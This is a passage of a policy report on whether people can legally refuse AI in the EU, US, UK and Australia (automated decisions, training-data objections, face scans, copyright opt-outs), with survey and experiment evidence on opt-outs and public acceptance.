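Neither the EU nor the United States gives people a general right to refuse AI. Whether a patient can refuse AI note-taking, for example, depends on the country, the state and often the clinic. Separate laws cover decisions made by AI, companies' use of personal data to train it, AI features in products and services, and facial recognition. Few organisations publish how many people use these rights. The available figures are mostly low, but they don't show how many people wanted to refuse.

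### Decisions made by AI

The broadest of these rights is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A loan refusal or job rejection would normally count, but a film recommendation would not.

The right to refuse an automated decision doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank that can use the contract exception must therefore let a rejected borrower appeal, but it doesn't have to offer a human decision from the start.

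The word "solely" also lets an employer argue that a human made the decision if software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter glances at the top 20. European courts have limited this argument. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

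In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this moved away from a general ban. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed signs that national governments in the Council of the EU would keep the existing structure.

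Later drafts kept it but made the contract exception easier to use. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the May draft, would let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Today, a bank that employs loan officers may struggle to argue that it needs software to decide. With this clarification, employing them would no longer count against the bank, and more borrowers could only appeal the software's decision.

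The EU's AI Act puts duties on organisations but doesn't give individuals a right to opt out. Wang and colleagues note that it classes certain recruitment systems as high-risk. Employers using these systems will have to tell applicants so and assign competent people to oversee them. Applicants significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation, but not to demand a hiring process without AI.

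The EU AI Act lets people refuse to take part in real-world tests of unfinished high-risk systems, except in some law enforcement cases. It also bans some uses outright, such as most software that infers workers' emotions. A ban protects people without requiring them to read a notice or identify themselves as objectors.

Many of the Act's duties have not started yet. The Council gave final approval to a set of simplifications in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the postponed deadlines took effect in July. The main duties for recruitment systems now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

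Several US state privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling used in important decisions. Virginia's law, in force since 2023, covers decisions about loans, housing, insurance and health care, among others. It also lists employment, but it exempts the data that employers collect from job applicants, so it doesn't help applicants refuse AI screening.

California's new rules will cover applicants. They have exceptions for appeals and some hiring software, and they apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company doesn't have to offer an opt-out if a person who knows how to interpret the software's output reviews it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. This gives companies a reason to put a competent person in charge of every decision, or to claim that they have.

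New York City gives applicants less, since employers can refuse the alternative process that their notices must mention.

Campaigners have asked for a broader "right to a human". In 2022 the Biden administration's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* recommended that people be able to opt out in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". New York legislators introduced a bill with similar rights the next year, but it didn't pass that session. Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2024 that promised an appeal to a human where technically feasible, then postponed it before it took effect. In 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

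Some states require a human to make certain decisions, even if nobody asks for one. Under a California law in force since 2025, only a doctor or other qualified health professional may deny insurance coverage for treatment as not medically necessary. Software may assist, so this isn't a right to avoid AI. But it also protects patients who don't know the law or are too ill to fill in a form.

### Personal data used to train AI

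Companies that train AI on Europeans' personal data often claim a "legitimate interest", a legal ground for using data without consent if the company's reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to such use for reasons specific to their situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. People have an unconditional right to object only when their data is used for direct marketing.

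An article in the Commission's Omnibus proposal would have named AI development as a possible legitimate interest and, in return, given people an unconditional right to object. The Council's Cypriot presidency suggested deleting the whole article in April 2026. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency's explanatory note, said the article added little because data protection authorities already accepted legitimate interest as a ground for AI development. It also said an unconditional right to object "may prove challenging" for technical reasons. For example, a company can drop someone's posts from its next training run, but it can't easily remove what an existing model has learned from them.

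On October 21, 2026, governments agreed on a negotiating position that restored the permission for companies but not the stronger right for individuals. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the new article merely refers to the existing right to object, which would have applied anyway. Cornelißen instead reads the reference as extending that right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Under either reading, people can object when a company relies on legitimate interest, but the company can still argue that its reasons are stronger.

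None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, and the European Parliament should settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Negotiations on a final text can't start until Parliament has a position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Campaigners will press Parliament to require consent instead. They cite a YouGov poll in which most respondents opposed training without prior permission, even if people could opt out later (Palstra, 2026, *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*).

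### AI features and face scans

People have few legal rights to refuse an AI feature in a product they already use. One exception is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer at least one way of ranking content that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Someone who dislikes the AI assistant in an office program can usually turn it off only if the company provides a setting for that, and otherwise has to change programs.

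Recording laws can give patients some of the protection that a law on AI would. AI note-taking software typically records the conversation between doctor and patient, then drafts an entry for the medical record. California and several other US states require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, which in effect makes AI note-taking opt-in. In states where only one person has to agree, the doctor's consent is enough, and a patient who objects may have to rely on the clinic's policy.

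Whether people can refuse face recognition depends on who is using it and why. Under the GDPR, a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to identify someone by their face. Illinois requires companies to get written consent. At US airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) lets passengers ask for an ordinary identity check instead. US citizens may refuse to be photographed at the border, but since December 2025 the government has been able to require photos of foreigners entering or leaving the country. People generally can't opt out of police cameras that compare passing faces with a watch list, because wanted people could then avoid being identified.

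### How many people refuse?

Delta Air Lines introduced face scans throughout an international terminal in Atlanta in 2018. About 25,000 Delta passengers used the terminal each week, and the airline reported that fewer than 2% opted out. That figure comes from a company promoting the system, covers only one terminal, and does not show how many passengers knew they had a choice. The TSA does not appear to regularly publish a national refusal rate for its own scans.

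Official figures are also scarce for AI note-taking. Clinics usually record consent one patient at a time, and the United States seems to have no national count of how many patients decline. A hospital could publish its own refusal rate, but a low rate would be hard to interpret if some doctors explained the software fully while others mentioned it only briefly.

Meta began training AI on adult European users' public posts and comments in May 2025. It notified users beforehand and gave them a form to object. No official count of the objections appears to be public. Even after someone objects, Meta can still use a photo of them or a post about them if another user shared it.

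England has better figures, although they concern health data in general. Since 2018 a national opt-out has let patients stop health bodies from using their confidential information for research and planning. In May 2021 the National Health Service (NHS) announced that it would start collecting records from family doctors' surgeries in a central database. Patients had about six weeks to keep their records out.

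Doctors, campaigners and newspapers then spread the news. Nearly 1.3 million people used the national opt-out in June, bringing the total to about three million, or roughly 5% of patients. The government delayed the programme to September and in July postponed it without a new date. Refusals and protest rose together here, unlike in England a century earlier, when the anti-vaccination movement shrank as more parents claimed exemptions.

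Some people in England's official opt-out count may have wrongly thought they had refused the new database. The national opt-out, which patients could complete online, only limited how the NHS and others could use their records once collected. To stop the collection itself, patients had to give their surgery a separate form.

### What separates a guarantee from a nominal right

People can use an opt-out only if they know about it. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that notices about face recognition at the border were sometimes missing or out of date, and gave travellers limited information about how to refuse. Passengers who saw no sign and looked into the camera would have counted as accepting the scan.

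A notice can also leave out the option people want. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025 over emails and a blog post about its office software. Microsoft had added its AI assistant, Copilot, to about 2.7 million Australians' subscriptions and raised the annual price of the personal plan by 45%. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told these customers to accept the change or cancel, when they could also have kept their old plan without Copilot at the old price. Customers saw this option only after they started to cancel. Microsoft apologised the following month for not being clearer and offered refunds.

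More detail can change people's answers even when they already know they have a choice. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025), Katharine Lawrence and colleagues asked about 100 patients in New York about AI note-taking. About 82% said they would consent after a basic description, but only 55% after hearing more about the software, how it stored data and which companies were involved. The patients were answering a survey rather than deciding at an appointment, but their answers suggest that a clinic's refusal rate depends partly on how much its staff explain.

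Refusing should also take little effort. When Meta first planned to train on Europeans' posts in 2024, it asked people to explain on its objection form how the training would affect them. After talks with Ireland's data protection regulator, Meta simplified the form for the 2025 launch. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission wanted websites to obey a browser setting that accepts or rejects cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors. This could have made refusal easier on many sites at once. According to Cornelißen, governments deleted that requirement but kept a rule that people must be able to refuse with one click.

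A refusal also has to last, because a company that can ask again the next day will eventually get some people to agree when they are in a hurry. Under the governments' position, a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again about the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months, and Rudl reports that Germany thought three would be enough. California's waiting period for automated decisions is 12 months. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch Facebook and Instagram users to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling.

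A refusal can come too late to work fully, particularly for training data. Objecting to Meta after training began could keep a person's posts out of later models, but it couldn't easily undo what earlier models had learned. The NHS first planned to keep any records it had collected before a patient objected. In July 2021 ministers promised to delete them instead, so that patients who heard about the programme late would not lose the choice.

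People also need to be able to refuse without a penalty. The TSA says that passengers who decline a face scan won't lose their place in the queue, but a traveller who is late for a flight may not want to risk it. Job applicants have more to fear, because an employer might privately regard those who refuse as difficult. California bans retaliation, but a rejected applicant would still find it hard to prove that refusing was the reason.

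The alternative to AI must also work. A human reviewer who sees the software's score first and has two minutes for each file may just follow the score. The Amsterdam ruling against Uber shows that courts can examine whether humans were really involved in a decision, but drivers had to lose their accounts and go to court first. Someone who opts out of AI in advance has no decision to challenge, and may never learn that the human assessor used the software's score.

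Finally, people need proof that the organisation honoured their refusal. Between 2015 and 2018, a coding error in software used by English doctors' surgeries kept about 150,000 patients' objections from reaching the NHS body that handled their data, so the body went on sharing their information for research and planning. The patients had no way of seeing that their objections had not been passed on.

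AI note-taking can create the same problem with consent. In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that a clinic used AI to record an appointment without permission. According to the lawsuit, the medical notes included a statement that the patient had agreed. If this is true, anyone who measured consent from the clinic's records would have counted this patient as willing. Sending patients a dated confirmation would let them check the record, and they are the people most likely to spot an error.

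### Why few people may refuse

A low refusal rate can come from contentment, ignorance or obstruction. If w is the share of people who want to refuse, k the share of those who know they can, and s the share of those who try and succeed, then

refusal rate = w × k × s.

The formula assumes that everyone who wants to refuse and knows how will try. The table shows three hypothetical organisations with the same refusal rate.

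| Main reason for the low rate | Want to refuse | Know they can | Succeed | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | 1% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Ignorance | 20% | 5% | 100% | 1% |
| Obstruction | 20% | 100% | 5% | 1% |

The 99% uptake comes close to measuring acceptance only in the first case. Resignation could also explain the uptake, since people who expect a company to use their data anyway may not bother to object, even if they know how and the form is short.

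An organisation could find out which explanation applies by changing one thing at a time. For example, it could send a clearer notice to a random half of its customers. If 10% of them refused, compared with 1% of the other half, ignorance would explain much of the original low refusal rate. Giving a random half a one-click form would test for obstruction in the same way. Companies routinely run experiments like these on the wording of their advertisements.

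England came close to such a test by accident in 2021. The national opt-out had existed for three years, and fewer than 3% of patients had used it. Publicity then helped raise the figure to about 5%. The earlier rate was probably low partly because some patients did not know they could opt out. But patients had also learned of a new plan to collect their records, which gave some who already knew about the opt-out a reason to use it.

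Complaints are as hard to interpret as refusals. New York City began enforcing its law on automated hiring tools in July 2023, and over the next two years the department responsible received only two complaints about them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 published bias audits and 13 of the required notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only certain tools and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify.

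New York's state comptroller then audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors also tested the complaints system by calling the city's helpline, which misdirected three-quarters of their calls. Applicants who never received a notice would have had little reason to call.

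## Does a right to refuse make people more willing to accept AI?

American job seekers prefer AI hiring systems that let them ask for a human assessor from the start, but having a human make the decision matters about twice as much to them. In polls, many people want more than an opt-out. They want to be asked for permission before AI is used on them or their data. The British government proposed replacing a permission rule with an opt-out, but a strong backlash led it to stop supporting the idea.

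### Choosing between hiring systems

The most direct test is a conjoint experiment by Wang and colleagues with 1,919 US job seekers, three-quarters of whom said AI had evaluated them before. Each saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and picked the one they would rather be evaluated by. The systems differed in who made the decision and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). Some also offered an explanation, the option of a human evaluator from the start, a human review after a rejection or an independent audit for bias.

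The opt-out, which offered a human from the start, raised the probability that people chose a system by 12.9 percentage points. When only one of two systems had it, people chose that system about 63% of the time. An appeal raised the probability by 15.6 points, an explanation by 12.8 and a bias audit by 6.8. Having a human make the final decision, with AI only suggesting or screening, raised it by 27.2 points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, so the opt-out had about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections by nine percentage points.

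An employer couldn't expect an opt-out to make up for taking people out of the decision. When AI decided alone, job seekers chose the system 32% of the time. The opt-out had the same effect in these systems as in the others, which implies that job seekers would choose them about 38% of the time with an opt-out and 26% without one. If AI made suggestions and a human decided, they would choose the system about 54% of the time even without an opt-out.

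Strangely, the opt-out was worth as much when a human was already deciding. If people wanted it only to get a human decision, they would have had little use for it in those systems. Some may have wanted an assessor who hadn't seen the AI's suggestion, and others may have liked having a choice. Some participants may also have counted the features listed as "available" without working out what each would add. Nearly all (92%) could say afterwards that the error rate had varied, so they were paying attention, but they may still not have thought through how the features fit together.

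### Do people want an opt-out more when AI makes more mistakes?

The opt-out's effect hardly depended on how often the software made mistakes. When a system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, the opt-out made it 12.2 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Wang and colleagues estimated that this effect grew by only 0.5 percentage points when the error rate tripled to 30%.

A change that small is not statistically significant, but this alone is weak evidence that there was no effect. A survey of 50 people would probably find no significant change either, because it would be too small to detect one. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, a test of whether the data can rule out a change big enough to matter. Before examining the data, they decided that any change of up to 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. A feature passes if the 90% confidence interval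 for the change, roughly the range of values that fit the data, lies within those limits.

The interval for the opt-out ran from −0.016 to 0.026, so it passed and would have passed even with limits of 0.03. If the opt-out's value had tripled along with the errors, the change would have been about 0.24. The appeal and the bias audit also passed. Human involvement failed because its value seemed to fall by 0.046 as errors rose, but that fall was no longer significant under a different statistical model.

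These results suggest that people would still want an opt-out if employers improved their software, at least within the range the experiment covered. Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one in ten qualified applicants. People might care less about opting out of software that wrongly rejected one in a thousand.

### From preferring a system to accepting it

Participants couldn't reject both systems in a pair, so their choices alone don't show acceptance. But they also rated how acceptable each system was on a five-point scale. The features affected these ratings in the same direction as the choices and ranked in a similar order. The opt-out therefore made systems more acceptable as well as more likely to be chosen, though Wang and colleagues don't report how many people it moved from rejecting a system to accepting it.

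Many participants seem to have stayed unconvinced. When asked separately whether an employer has the right to make hiring decisions using AI, they averaged 2.85 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint. They averaged 3.24 when asked whether they intended to apply to employers that do this.

Participants in the experiment could also opt out without waiting weeks for a human assessor or worrying that asking for one would annoy the employer, so they had little reason to turn the option down. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which rejected loan applicants cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. The effect of offering a slow human alternative could be much smaller than 0.129.

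This was also not a good test of the signal effect, in which people take an opt-out as a warning. Participants saw each system's error rate on the screen, so they had little left to infer from the offer. If some did find it suspicious, they were outnumbered or outweighed by those who liked it. Employers rarely state an error rate in real job postings, so applicants might infer more from the offer there.

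Finally, everyone in the sample was looking for work, so the experiment didn't measure acceptance among people who will never face the software.

### Cost and accuracy in British permit decisions

Human involvement mattered much less in an older British experiment. Horvath, James and colleagues surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019, nearly three years before ChatGPT's release, for *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023). Participants chose between AI systems for deciding work visa applications, and then between AI systems for issuing parking permits. None of the systems let applicants refuse AI.

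The table compares the two experiments. Each figure is the change in the probability of choosing a system. Where parking permits have two figures, the first is for a policy that gave officials little discretion and the second is for one that gave them a lot.

| Improvement | Hiring (Wang and colleagues) | Visas (Horvath and colleagues) | Parking (Horvath and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human option from the start | 0.13 | Not tested | Not tested |
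| Right to appeal | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.12 |
| More human involvement | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| Fewer errors | 0.29 (30% to 10%) | 0.18 (20% to 1%) | 0.15 / 0.11 (20% to 1%) |
| Lower cost | Not tested | 0.20 (£1,000 to £10) | 0.18 / 0.18 (£100 to £10) |

One reason for the difference is how the researchers described human involvement. Wang and colleagues compared systems in which a human decided with systems in which AI decided alone. In the British experiment, an administrator processed every application, and the algorithm's share of the decision varied from 25% to 100%. A 25% share of a decision is hard to picture, so participants may not have given it much weight. The size of each effect also depends on how far apart the options are, and most people would notice the difference between £10 and £1,000.

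The British participants were also judging visa systems that would mostly affect other people. That can't be the whole explanation, because they cared no more about human involvement in decisions on parking permits, which many of them might need. When officials had wide discretion to award permits for need or caring responsibilities, participants slightly preferred 25% human involvement to none, but 75% made no clear difference. Perhaps they trusted an algorithm more than a council official to treat neighbours equally.

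The British experiment is relevant to opt-outs mainly because it included cost, which the hiring experiment did not. Raising the price of a parking permit from £10 to £50 made people about 10 percentage points less likely to choose a system. A human alternative would presumably be less popular if it raised fees for everyone, although neither experiment tested that trade-off. People favored systems with appeals in both experiments, and appeals usually cost less than a parallel human service because only people who are unhappy with a decision use them.

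### AI for other people

Acceptance includes letting others use a technology that you would avoid yourself. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 US adults about 12 uses of chatbots and robots that respond to people's feelings and behaviour. One would alert them when an elderly parent fell, and another would monitor a hospital patient's emotional state and tell the care team about signs of distress. For each use, participants said whether they would seek it out, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed "for others who wanted to use it".

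People were more glad that others could have these services than keen to use them themselves. The difference averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than one step on the original five-point scale, and appeared in all 12 cases. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI lowest averaged 0.45 for seeking the services out and 0.69 for being glad that others had them.

This fits the idea that people tolerate AI more easily when nobody has to use it, but doesn't test it, because the other people in the question wanted the service and no version described people who had no choice. Someone might be glad that a willing patient can have emotional monitoring and still object to a hospital that monitors everyone who doesn't opt out. Some of the gap may also reflect need, since a participant whose parents are dead has no use for a fall alarm but no reason to object to others having one.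 Mathur and colleagues also told participants to assume that the AI performed at least as well as an average person, which removed one common reason for objecting.

A fairer test would describe the same hospital system to three groups. The first would read that it monitors only patients who ask for it, the second that it monitors everyone except those who refuse, and the third that it monitors everyone. The difference in acceptance between the second and third groups would show the effect of the opt-out.

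### What people tell pollsters

Polls find that people use AI far more readily than they let it make decisions about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults surveyed by the university's researchers had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. The rest want a human involved in every case, including for applicants who would never think to opt out.

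Patients also want more control. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 US adults that the Pew Research Center carried out in June. About half (53%) said they had little or no say over whether a health provider used AI in their care. 63% wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with the amount they had. Almost half (46%) didn't know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, which makes it hard for them to refuse it.

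People who want more say may want to give permission, to be able to refuse, or to talk to their doctor. The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* reports the results of another US survey, which was designed to separate some of these wishes. In November 2025 the polling company Verasight invited people attending a public health conference to suggest questions, and a research programme at the university supplied three.

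| Use of AI | Ask my permission each time | Tell me each time, no permission needed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and treatment | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Taking notes or writing visit summaries | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Billing and scheduling | 45% | 39% | 16% |

The Michigan researchers conclude that opt-outs may not be enough to meet patients' expectations. The figures for diagnosis and treatment support this, since a narrow majority wanted doctors to ask permission every time, but 54% would let a doctor use AI for note-taking without asking. The survey also left out the option most relevant here, in which the doctor tells patients about the AI and stops using it if they object. Some people who chose permission, and some who wanted only to be told, might have been satisfied with that. Others might have preferred to give permission once instead of at every appointment.

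In the YouGov poll that Palstra reports, between 73% and 87% of respondents in each of six EU countries objected to tech firms training AI on personal data without prior consent, even with a chance to opt out afterwards. YouGov surveyed at least 1,000 adults in each country from November 11 to 18, 2026. The poll was commissioned by People vs Big Tech, which is campaigning against the EU proposal that would make such training easier. The group published its own summary of the results and provides the full tables only on request.

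A campaign group benefits from a question that produces a large majority, but even after a generous allowance for wording, a lot of opposition remains. Offering a later opt-out didn't win most people over, though it may have won over some. If YouGov had asked half the respondents about training with no opt-out, and 95% had objected, the opt-out would have reduced opposition by around 10 or 20 points. Nobody asked that question, so the poll can't show whether the opt-out reduced opposition, increased it or made no difference.

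Distrust may also limit the effect of an opt-out. Between 52% and 72% of the same respondents didn't trust companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI to protect their personal data when developing AI, so they had little reason to trust them to honour an objection.

Some people say their main complaint about AI is the lack of choice. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, one woman says she uses AI only in ways that companies have "foisted on me", and that she switched search engines and email providers to avoid it. The polling firm concludes that for many Americans the problem is that nobody gave them a choice. But it bases this on written answers and doesn't report how many people feel that way or how many would accept AI if they could turn it off.

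### Britain tries to replace consent with an opt-out

In Britain, AI developers generally need a licence to copy protected works for commercial training. In late 2024, the government consulted on changing this. Its preferred option would let developers use copyrighted works by default unless the owners reserved their rights. A novelist would then have had to act to legally keep a book out of commercial training, which isn't necessary now.

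The government presented this as a way to serve both sides. It also consulted on three other options: letting developers use works with no opt-out, leaving the law alone, and strengthening it by requiring licences in all cases. Of the 11,512 responses, about 10,000 came through an online survey. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the online results for three of the four options, and Birketts' *Copyright and AI training* gives the fourth.

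| Option | Support among online responses | What happens to a work if its owner does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% | Stays out of training |
| Leave the law alone | 7% | Stays out of commercial training |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out | 3% | Developers may use it |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% | Developers may use it |

So the opt-out was less popular than doing nothing, and about 95% of these respondents chose an option that kept prior consent for commercial training. The people and organisations who responded chose to do so and were not a sample of the public. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that fewer responses reflected the views of the technology sector. More than 3,000 responses were based on template letters, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report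 on copyright and AI*. But even if all 3,000 came through the online survey and backed licensing, support for licensing would still be about 83% without them.

Creators had financial reasons to object as well as reasons of principle. The lawyers Berry and Huang explain that the creative industries feared developers would use their work without paying and then compete with them directly. A perfect opt-out would have met much of that concern, because creators could have refused and then charged for a licence, but they didn't expect it to be perfect. The British Copyright Council, whose members represent more than 500,000 creators and performers, called the government's approach "ineffective, unworkable and damaging" in its *BCC Copyright and AI Submission*. A photographer might reserve the rights on a personal website while copies of the same pictures stayed available elsewhere.

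Money, practicality and loss of control all gave British creators reason to object, so the consultation can't show how much of the anger was reactance. It does show that offering a right to refuse can provoke opposition when people already have a stronger right. People in the hiring experiment liked the opt-out when the alternative was the same system without one, whereas British creators compared an opt-out with the licence rule they already had.

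People who supported the opt-out tended to compare it with a different baseline, in which developers could use everything. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta helped pay for, calls the EU's similar opt-out balanced because owners keep control that they would lose under that baseline. Biga adds that it needs clear, standardised signals that software can read, so that owners know when an objection counts. Keller (2025), who was not funded by the industry and responded to the British consultation for the Open Future Foundation, also considered the EU's approach a sensible balance.

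### The government retreats

The government began to back away from the opt-out within months. By May 2025, sources close to the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, described it as just one of several options, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. The two Houses of Parliament then clashed over copyright and AI. To settle the dispute, the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment of all four options by March 18, 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright*.

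On that day Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option". It had already admitted that stating a preference was a mistake. The law did not change, and lawyers disagree about what the government intends. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) says the government ruled out letting developers train with no opt-out, while Osborne Clarke says all the options are still open.

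Dropping the preference calmed some opponents but didn't end the dispute. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, told a minister in a letter of October 13 that many in the creative industries were relieved, but that the government had yet to say what it would do instead (House of Commons, 2026). Some creators have moved on to a related demand, much as smart meter campaigners won the right to opt out and then fought the fee. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, for a law that would make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they train on. Creators need that information whether the law requires a licence or lets them object, since they can't enforce either without knowing who has used their work.

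### The dispute reaches Australia

Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025. According to a letter from the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in July 2026 that no company should use Australian work for AI without the artist's control, and that anything less was theft. By September, ministers were reportedly considering legal protection for developers that paid into a fund or made a set number of deals with rights holders.

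Creators' groups objected, as they had in Britain. News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders wrote to Albanese on October 19 that the ideas would reduce their control by "flipping the default". Three days later, all 23 members of Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance urged Australia not to introduce an opt-out (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). These groups have a commercial interest in the outcome, and they were reacting to press reports, since the government had published no draft law by early November.

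The reported plans may not include an opt-out in the usual sense. One is a form of collective licensing, in which a single body grants permission on behalf of many owners and divides the money among them. Creators might be paid under such a scheme without taking any action, which the British proposal did not guarantee. The rights holders still object because developers could use a work before its owner had agreed.

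## Can an individual opt-out answer the objections people have to AI?

A guaranteed opt-out can spare a job applicant from AI screening, but it doesn't help a recruiter whose job the software takes over. Most of the worries about AI that Americans reported in 2026 are more like the recruiter's, in that an individual opt-out wouldn't address them. A community's right to refuse is a better fit for a few of these worries, such as the noise and water use of data centres, because the harm falls on a whole town. Some communities have had that kind of right over nuclear waste for decades, and a few have agreed to take the waste.

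### Which worries can one person refuse?

An opt-out fits best when people object to what AI does to them, as in medical care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. A patient who can insist on a doctor avoids most of what causes this discomfort. But about half of US adults also expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, and one patient's refusal won't change how a clinic works.

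Two other surveys covered wider harms. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share of adults who saw a "high risk" of various consequences as AI grows. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked about personal data in *Americans and AI 2026*.

| Worry | Share of US adults | What refusing AI does about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI in diagnosis and treatment | 60% uncomfortable | Removes it for that patient, if a doctor does the work |
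| Less secure personal information | 71% expect it | Helps with data the person controls |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% see a high risk | Protects the refuser's own habits |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% see a high risk | Nothing |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% see a high risk | Very little |
| More economic inequality | 54% see a high risk | Nothing |
| Human extinction | 33% see a high risk | Nothing |

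The survey questions differ too much to rank the worries precisely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but nearly half of them were only "somewhat" concerned.

In Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He can refuse to ride in one, but freight companies will decide whether to buy them. Customers can save some jobs by refusing to deal with AI. A company that replaces 100 call-centre workers with AI but lets callers ask for a person would still need about five of the workers if 5% of callers asked, and about 40 if 40% did. Refusal by 40% of customers would amount to a boycott, and few opt-outs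 have come close to that rate.

Other harms reach people who never use AI. They can still appear in a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording, and they pay more for electricity when data centres push up prices. A catastrophic accident would harm them along with everyone else. In a survey reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 69% of US adults said AI would weaken the bonds between people. Someone who turns down an AI companion may still see less of friends who spend their time with one.

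Many people also object on behalf of others. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally, so at least 8% thought it was bad for society but not for themselves. A right to protect themselves offers these people little.

A great deal of opposition to AI persists even though people are mostly free to refuse chatbots. About half of US adults don't use them, according to Gottfried and colleagues, yet 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, but they were also the most likely to expect it to harm society. Opposition might be even higher if chatbots were compulsory, so these figures don't show that the freedom to refuse has no effect.

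Some of that opposition is about who holds power. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a poll in which voters of both parties said the public should decide AI's future, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. An opt-out gives people a say over their own use but leaves the companies in charge of everything else. The poll was for a group founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. AI also came last among the 13 issues in the poll, so people may hold strong views on AI without voting on them.

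### Does a community veto make nuclear waste more acceptable?

Governments have struggled for decades to find places for used nuclear fuel, which stays dangerous for thousands of years. In *Nuclear Waste Facility Siting in Federal Systems*, Jenkins-Smith, Silva and Bonano (2012) asked Americans about two ways of choosing sites for underground repositories. In one, the federal government picks the sites and directs the states and communities to accept them. In the other, communities volunteer and experts choose the most suitable. The researchers described both as bringing thousands of jobs and large investments.

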